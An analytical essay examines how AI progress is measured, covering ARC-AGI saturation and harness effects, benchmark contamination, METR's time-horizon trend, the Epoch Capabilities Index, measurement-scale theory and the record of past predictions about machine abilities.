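The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and notes that both only matched earlier records. So ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 16 months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

Some of that apparent acceleration is probably real, but more people were also trying. The first ARC contest, in 2020, offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, while the 2024 contest offered over $1 million and drew 1,430. Contest programs also scored far higher than language models for years, reaching about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024, so progress on ARC-AGI-1 looks much smoother if you count every kind of machine.

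Whether a benchmark counts as beaten also depends on the pass mark. Zhan and colleagues complain that researchers choose pass marks without a good reason, declaring one language test beaten at 90% and the Turing test beaten when a chatbot fools 40% of judges. By December 2024, AI had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-1, the score that ARC Prize's contests required for the grand prize, but it took longer to reach 95%.

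Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose almost as quickly as in the model's fast case. The best score at launch was about 5%, QbitAI reported in September 2026, and ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* gives Astra 97.6% fourteen months after launch. That is a little under 6 of the model's units a year. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only about 2 units a year between January and November 2025, when Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without web search or other tools. Someone could therefore argue for either speed by choosing the benchmark that supports it, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and a unit of difficulty in mathematics may not equal a unit in an exam that covers many subjects.

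The launch and later scores for FrontierMath also come from different sets of problems. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, though. Even if errors kept every model from getting credit for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, a score of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest.

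If ARC-AGI-3 has been beaten, it was beaten faster than the other benchmarks. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%. A month later, after ARC Prize had changed the human baseline from the second-best of ten players to one nearer the middle, Opus led with 0.5%. These scores are too close to zero for the rankings to be meaningful.

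In a February 2026 post, François Chollet predicted that the benchmark would last about a year and warned that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it directly. A user quotes the post in a Hacker News thread where intenex also commented. After Astra's results in September, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He was reasonable to infer the speed of progress from how long the benchmark lasted, but scores may also have risen quickly because companies targeted it, as he had warned. He had apparently ruled out that explanation at launch, when he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

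### Astra's two scores

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

Memory improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with extra reasoning switched off. That was 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, because a model that remembers what it has worked out doesn't have to work it out again.

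OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% instead of the official 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

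Chollet replied that software made specially for the benchmark was off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair, provided the company reported them and their cost. An earlier experiment supports this distinction. Researchers wrote harnesses after seeing only three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A person's strategy had solved the first game and didn't transfer to the other, whereas a better memory should help with any game.

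Astra's 62.7% is the better score for comparing it with other models, because they all played under the same conditions. Constantin notes that many reports, including one in her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although those scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% score is better for judging whether a machine can learn these games, because human testers could remember what they had just been thinking and would have done much worse otherwise. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

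So ARC-AGI-3 either stayed difficult for machines for less than six months or is still somewhat difficult for them. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two scores on 28 October.

The episode also weakens Lukas Donkers's claim, in Push to Talk, that an unsolved ARC-AGI-3 was strong evidence against AGI. Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure came from the test software, which threw away the model's reasoning after every move.

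### Practice, search and wrong answer keys

A high score can also mislead, most obviously when test questions, or very similar ones, get into a model's training data. This is called contamination. ARC Prize keeps its official test tasks private, but it found a possible sign of contamination when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid puzzles. The model received each grid as numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC-AGI uses.

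This doesn't prove that the model had seen the private tasks, because the code is public. But a company can train a model for the private tasks without having them. It can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked. If the private tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, the model has in effect practised for them. *ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize believes something like this happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. ARC Prize therefore made the third version's private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

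OpenAI acknowledged training the tested version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks. The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* objects that people, not o3, decided it should practise, and that a general intelligence would face countless unfamiliar tasks for which nobody had arranged any practice. "Cheated" is too strong, since ARC published those tasks for training. But the objection is right about what the score means, because getting 87% after practice doesn't show that a system would do as well without it.

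Claude Opus 5 is a less clear case. It scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, four times the previous record, and ARC Prize credited better reasoning. But the model was developed after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Better reasoning and training on similar games may both have contributed to the ARC-AGI-3 score.

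Pfister and Jud object to the older puzzles themselves. Each has one correct answer, and the example pairs let a program check a possible rule before submitting an answer. A program can therefore combine simple operations, such as mirroring and recolouring, until some combination fits all the examples. They think o3 succeeded this way, and that the method wouldn't work for most problems in life, where you can't test thousands of solutions first. The high-scoring version of o3 did make 1,024 attempts at each task, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per task, compared with about $5 for a person. ARC Prize suggested a similar explanation, but admitted that it was partly guessing how o3 used those attempts.

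ARC-AGI-3 partly answers this objection, because every wrong move in a game lowers the score. But thinking doesn't affect the score, so a machine can still try out any number of possible rules before it moves.

Errors in a test's answer key usually make machines look worse than they are. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. If a fifth of a test's listed answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly can score at most 80%. A score of 95% would be a bad sign, because the model would have to give many of the same wrong answers as the key. Correcting the key raises good models' scores even though the models haven't changed, which is another reason not to plot scores from different versions of a test as a single curve.

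### When nobody can write another test

In the December 2024 post about o3, Chollet proposed a way to recognize AGI that doesn't rely on any particular benchmark. He wrote that AGI will be here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI becomes "simply impossible". He said this long before Astra, so he didn't invent it to deny that Astra is AGI. His criterion also deals with contamination quite well, because developers can't train a model on a test that no one has thought of yet.

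But failing to find such tasks doesn't prove that finding one is impossible, so the criterion needs details that Chollet didn't supply, such as who must search and for how long.

It matters who searches for the tasks. OpenAI has little reason to publicize easy tasks that its models fail, whereas ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between people and machines and so has a strong incentive to keep finding them. Critics should take part too. Marcus (2026) complains in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, got an advance look at the model. It would be reasonable to pay anybody who finds a valid task, and to have strangers confirm that ordinary people can do it.

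The search also has to last long enough. ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022 and released it in March 2025. By December 2024 it had started on a third benchmark, which it set up a small game studio to make and released 15 months later. If Astra's 99.9% counts, machines then needed less than six months to master it. When a test takes longer to build than to solve, there will be times when no unsolved test exists because the next one isn't ready. A search that found nothing in a few weeks would mean very little. A year would be more convincing, with the same model available throughout so that the searchers don't have to start on a new one every few months.

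The hardest part is deciding which tasks count. A chatbot without a body can't fold laundry, which is clear without a benchmark, but Astra may already be close to passing if only short puzzles on a screen count. Marcus expects it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where answers can be checked. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with checkable answers, because the results have to be scored, so they may be looking for failures where machines are strongest.

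"Easy for regular humans" also needs a minimum share of people who can solve the task. Two in ten is too few, and eight or nine in ten would be closer to what most people mean by easy.

Taken literally, Chollet's criterion is also too strict, because failing a single odd puzzle could keep a machine from ever counting as AGI. A colour-blind man may be unable to sort red and green cards, which most children can do, but nobody concludes that he lacks general intelligence.

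A more useful measure would be the number of tasks searchers have to try before they find one that most people can do and the best machine can't. Humanity's Last Exam took specialists about five attempts for each question that stumped the models, though its questions were hard for people too. If equally determined searchers needed 5 attempts one year, 500 the next and 50,000 the year after that, for the same kinds of task, the gap between people and machines would clearly be closing, even if the searchers still found a task every time.

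## Is AI ability growing exponentially, and in what unit?

You need a unit of AI ability before you can say that it doubles. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that benchmark scores can't serve as that unit, because models soon saturate each test and scores on its replacement mean something else. People predicted explosive growth in machine intelligence long before anyone had a unit for it.

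In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He described the process but gave no rate. The roboticist Hans Moravec measured a rate for computer hardware. He calculated how much computing a given sum of money bought each year and compared it with his estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 1998 he compared rising computer performance to a flood that had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and record-keeping and was reaching the foothills.

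Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, published a cartoon as evidence of AI progress. In it, a man writes signs naming tasks only humans can do. Discarded signs for tasks such as playing master-level chess and recognizing faces cover the floor, while signs about common sense, cleaning a house and driving a car are still on the wall. The cartoon shows the list shrinking, but it can't show that ability grows exponentially, because nobody has measured how far apart the tasks are in difficulty.

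In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, reported finding "zero evidence" that intelligence was growing exponentially by any measure. He wrote that only the inputs, the resources people put into AI, were growing that way. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that intelligence is built in levels and each new level takes exponentially more complexity, so exponential progress in computing adds levels "linearly". Kelly considered this almost the opposite of an explosion. The two men largely agreed about the shape of the curve, but Kurzweil thought steady progress would be enough for AI to match people by 2029.

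### METR's time horizon

Kelly's objection was fair in 2017. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposed a unit that can double. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Collect over a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
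2. Pay professionals to do them, and average the times of those who succeed. Where no reliable times exist, use an estimate.
3. Have the AI system attempt each task six times, and check its successes for cheating.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the system's time horizon.
6. Do the same for other systems, and plot their horizons against their release dates.

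One of METR's tasks is to write software that processes payments and catches duplicates arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took nearly 24 hours on average to complete it. He praises the care METR took over its tasks, but thinks human time is a strange way to measure their difficulty.

The curve in step 4 uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's horizon, and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, then

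chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks, 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was close to this, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks near its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

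In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, because the main problem with these systems is reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It has measured 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

### How fast the horizon doubles

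On a chart where each step up the side multiplies the horizon by the same amount, exponential growth makes a straight line. How steep the line is depends on which models you include. METR (2026) gave the first three of these figures in January:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
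| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last figure comes from new measurements that METR published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

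The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that to find a model's upper limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The time horizon has no maximum, but the set of tasks can saturate like any other benchmark, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that it nearly had.

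The human times are unreliable too. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. That could make every horizon wrong without changing the doubling time. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, which would raise the line on the chart without changing its slope.

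In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would take a typical expert longer than the measured times, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

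These numbers are mainly about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives rougher estimates for other kinds of task, such as driving and operating a computer. The trends there were similarly exponential, though the horizons differed a lot.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the organization behind FrontierMath, measures progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, as in the model of benchmark scores described earlier. Hardly any two models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to place them all on one scale, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

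On this scale, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Before April 2024, it rose roughly half as fast. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. OpenAI's own version of the measure has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

So one respected measure multiplies by about ten every year, and another goes up by about 14 points. Here are three OpenAI models on both:

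| Model | Released | Time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150.0 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 61-fold, while the index rose by 24.2 points. A 61-fold increase is almost six doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a rise of about 4 points in the index. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about 5 points per doubling for the 80% horizon across the models METR has tested. If each doubling of the horizon always corresponds to the same rise in the index, the index grows linearly when the horizon grows exponentially.

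How much progress seems to be speeding up depends heavily on the measure. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon grew by less than 2 minutes a month. Between o1 and GPT-5, it grew by more than 21 minutes a month, 12 times as fast. Over the same periods, the index went from gaining 0.8 points a month to gaining 0.95, only about a fifth faster.

You might hope that more data would show which unit is the right one, but it can't. In the simple model of benchmarks, a system of ability *a* had a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)) at a task of difficulty *d*. Now define a new ability A = e^a and a new difficulty D = e^d. The formula becomes

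chance of success = A / (A + D)

If a rises by 1 every year, A multiplies by about 2.7 every year. So a grows linearly and A grows exponentially, but both versions predict the same score on every task in every year, and no test result could distinguish them. The second version is also METR's formula with b = 1, where A is the horizon and D is the time a person needs.

### What the numbers mean

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurements by which comparisons between their numbers make sense. Three of his types matter here:

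- On an *ordinal* scale, only the order means anything. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which. Notes from the Circus, an essay blog, points out that corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.
- On an *interval* scale, equal differences are equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.
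- On a *ratio* scale, zero means none, so you can also say that one thing is twice another. Length is an example.

The Epoch index is at best an interval scale, on which differences between scores are meaningful but ratios aren't. GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 has 19% more ability. Epoch could have chosen other numbers for its two reference models, which would have changed the percentage. Even the claim that each point represents the same amount of ability depends on the formula Epoch assumes.

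A system with twice the time horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability, even though time is a ratio scale and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in horizons around 2023 and 2024 may have required less improvement in ability for this reason.

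The unit would also stop being a useful measure of ability if machines fully caught up with people. A system that could do any task a person could, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon even though its ability was finite.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If you replace hours with their logarithms, or make any other change that keeps higher values higher, the models keep their rank order, and the date on which each first passed a fixed threshold stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon when it came out in February 2025, whether you call that 60 minutes or 5.9 doublings of a minute. Because these dates don't change, you can also say how many months one company is behind another. But the shape of the curve can change, so a claim that progress is accelerating, or that one improvement was bigger than another, may hold on one scale and not on another.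 Switching from the horizon to the Epoch index can change even the rank order, because the two use different tasks.

A finding from METR's 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic alarmed many people in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR described this as about two years of historical progress in one year, which is only right if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

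People also disagree about whether the speed-up is real and what caused it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace, but says the acceleration shows up once you include Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI, whereas the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

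### Altman's logarithm

The head of OpenAI says that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In an essay called *Three Observations*, which Notes from the Circus quotes, Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. As a formula:

intelligence = k × log₁₀(resources)

In Altman's formula, intelligence goes up by k every time resources grow tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that resources grow about tenfold a year. Its figures are yearly growth of 1.5 times in computing per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on computing and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms, which multiply to 11.25, rounded down to 10. If better algorithms count as resources, the formula predicts that intelligence will rise by the same amount every year, as the Epoch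 index roughly has. Kurzweil told Kelly nearly the same thing in 2017.

The formula needs a unit of intelligence, but anyone who prefers A to a in the formulas above could fit the same test results by saying that intelligence is proportional to resources, or to some power of them. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious than Altman. They say that exponential growth in resources may produce linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between.

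Altman could reply that his point holds in any unit, because each step that people care about costs many times as much as the one before. He also claims that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", which shifts the exponential from ability to value. Economic value can at least be measured in money, but Notes from the Circus objects that value depends on what people want as well as on the machine. For example, machine translation can lower a translator's rates without making her less intelligent.

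### Will the trend continue?

People who extrapolate these trends don't need to define intelligence. If the horizon has doubled every few months for years, they expect it to keep doubling. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares this with the first weeks of COVID, when there were only a few hundred cases outside China but the number was doubling quickly, though it says the case for AI is weaker because progress might level off.

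Their record so far is good. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. By March she had concluded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that her prediction was much too low. If Astra's horizon is a work week, or about 40 hours, it has reached the top of the range she gave in January, though METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

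They also have a mechanism, which is a quantified version of Good's argument. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software. If each doubling in software quality takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also provides about twice as many automated researchers, then the next doubling takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or three quarters, of the time. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow.

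Forethought thinks the first case is more likely, because software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. It measures software improvement by how much less computing power a new program needs to match an old one. This partly avoids the problem of units, because a ratio of computing power is the same in any unit. But Forethought admits that improvements that let programs do something new are harder to measure. Experiments also need computing power, and training a new model can take months, so either could slow the loop down.

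Other people expect the growth to follow an S-curve. METR says that an S-curve fits badly because growth hasn't slowed yet, and that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second point is right, but the first is weak because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. On the standard S-curve, a quantity that has reached 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential. Nobody could detect a gap that small in the horizon of Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval spans a factor of 13.

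But an S-curve is useful for forecasting only if its defenders say when the bend will come. The University of Pennsylvania preprint used METR's data and put the bend in the past, but METR's November results count against that. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a better reason to expect a bend. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding answers that work. Companies could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. The post's forecast was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and part of that period has already passed.

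### The horizon at the office

Naam objects that the trend describes tidy test problems. METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, and most jobs aren't like that. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October, these rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

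Under METR's formula, those rates give a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. That is a little slower than METR's trend, and 2.2 hours is far less than Astra's work week. But the 80% horizon barely rose, from roughly 13 minutes to 16. The agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. These estimates extrapolate far from only two groups of tasks, and OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which jobs they give to agents. Still, the estimates suggest that OpenAI's figures can show exponential growth or almost none, depending on the success rate used to define the horizon.

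Naam prefers the 80% horizon. Using more of OpenAI's data, and allowing for badly posed tasks and broken tools, he also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that forecasts based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The extrapolators' best reply is that such a gap is only a delay, since even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, or a little over two years at METR's latest rate. This reply holds only if the real horizon doubles as fast as the one on the tests, and Naam says that at 80% the gap is widening.

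Two other results from November support him. Epoch tried six models on real work from its own staff, and none met its standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A doubling time can't be calculated from a success rate of zero.

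### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

Kelly thought the whole argument about curves was based on the mistaken idea that intelligence is a single dimension. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He doubted that anyone could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence.

Notes from the Circus makes a more careful version of this argument, borrowed from the psychologist Joel Michell. For something to be a quantity, a larger amount of it has to be made up of smaller amounts, as two metres are made up of two lengths of one metre. Michell complained in 1997 that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental abilities without first checking that they have this structure. An IQ score shows how someone ranks against other people. Someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 70, because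 nobody has said what "twice" would mean.

The best argument for measuring ability with a single number comes from human testing. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others, and he proposed that a general factor lay behind all of them. Other researchers have found the same pattern ever since. AI models show a similar pattern, which is why Epoch's index can summarize so many benchmarks with one number.

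But test scores could rise together without any general factor. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that this would happen if separate abilities helped each other develop. A child who learns to read well, for example, can then learn more history and science. AI benchmark scores might also rise together simply because companies with more money and computing power can improve their models at everything at once.

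A formal definition of intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a machine's intelligence as its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Simplicity depends on which formal computer is used to describe the environment, and in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a perverse choice of computer can put almost any machine near the top of the scale. Notes from the Circus concludes from this that charts of benchmark scores suggest more confidence than the theory supports. That conclusion is too strong, because nobody builds a practical test around a perverse choice of computer. But Epoch also has to choose which benchmarks to include, and a different selection could change the scores.

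People who deny that intelligence is a quantity can therefore reject the phrase "exponential intelligence" and still accept METR's forecasts, which are about hours of software work. But the two sides expect different results when developers train a model hard on one kind of task. If there is a single underlying quantity, the model's other abilities should improve nearly as much. In recent years developers have used reinforcement learning mainly on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In METR's November results, models were improving exponentially at such tasks but still did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, which looks more like separate abilities growing at different speeds.

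## How well have lists of human-only tasks predicted what machines would do next?

Machine abilities grow at different speeds, so a good forecaster has to predict which human-only task machines will learn next, as well as when. People have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed.

### Four predictions for 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with his colleague Allen Newell. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they predicted that within ten years:

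- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Computers had already made a start on most of this. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon's examples. One program could find proofs of theorems, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a judge Simon trusted found interesting. Simon and Newell apparently assumed that further progress would be about as easy as the early progress had been.

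None of the predictions had clearly come true by the end of 1967. The chess prediction took until 1997, and even then people argued about it. Crocker (1997) pointed out in an email discussion that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in particular. He thought the computer probably wouldn't have survived the preliminary rounds of a real championship.

The date for the theorem could shift by thirty years, depending on what you consider important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. If that isn't important enough, the prediction may not have come true until OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026. Another candidate is an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Early career researcher responses to AI in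 math* (2026) dates its announcement to September 2026.

Simon and Newell were better at predicting what computers would do than when they would do it. Computers now play chess, prove theorems and write music that people admire, but chess and theorem proving came thirty to sixty years late. The prediction about psychology still hasn't come true.

The mathematician Richard Bellman made fun of Simon and Newell's predictions at the time. In his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, he offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." According to *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958), Bellman thought their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

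Bellman's joke describes a real asymmetry. A single program can disprove the claim that machines will never play good chess, but someone who predicts that they will can always ask for more time. Simon and Newell gave up this advantage by naming a deadline, though Simon doesn't seem to have minded missing it. When Rapaport asked him in 1998 where he had published the chess prediction, Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology". In the same exchange, he said he would make them again in an equivalent position (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

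Simon and Newell had also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Around 1983, an MIT professor writing in The New York Review of Books called that ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago". He was reviewing a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck about Japan's Fifth Generation project, which planned to spend a decade building machines that could reason, make judgments and understand speech. He thought the project had very little chance of full success.

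He was right about the Japanese project, which ended in the early 1990s without producing such machines. Calling the whole ambition absurd looks much riskier now. It requires knowing what every later method will be unable to do, while a person can doubt a ten-year plan with only some idea of how hard the problem is.

### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the opposite mistake to Simon's. They argued that computers are good at work that people can reduce to rules. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take in so much at once.

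In 2004, it was reasonable to think that driving would remain a human task. That year, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2010, Google announced that its cars had been driving themselves in traffic. Its sister company Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was also carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

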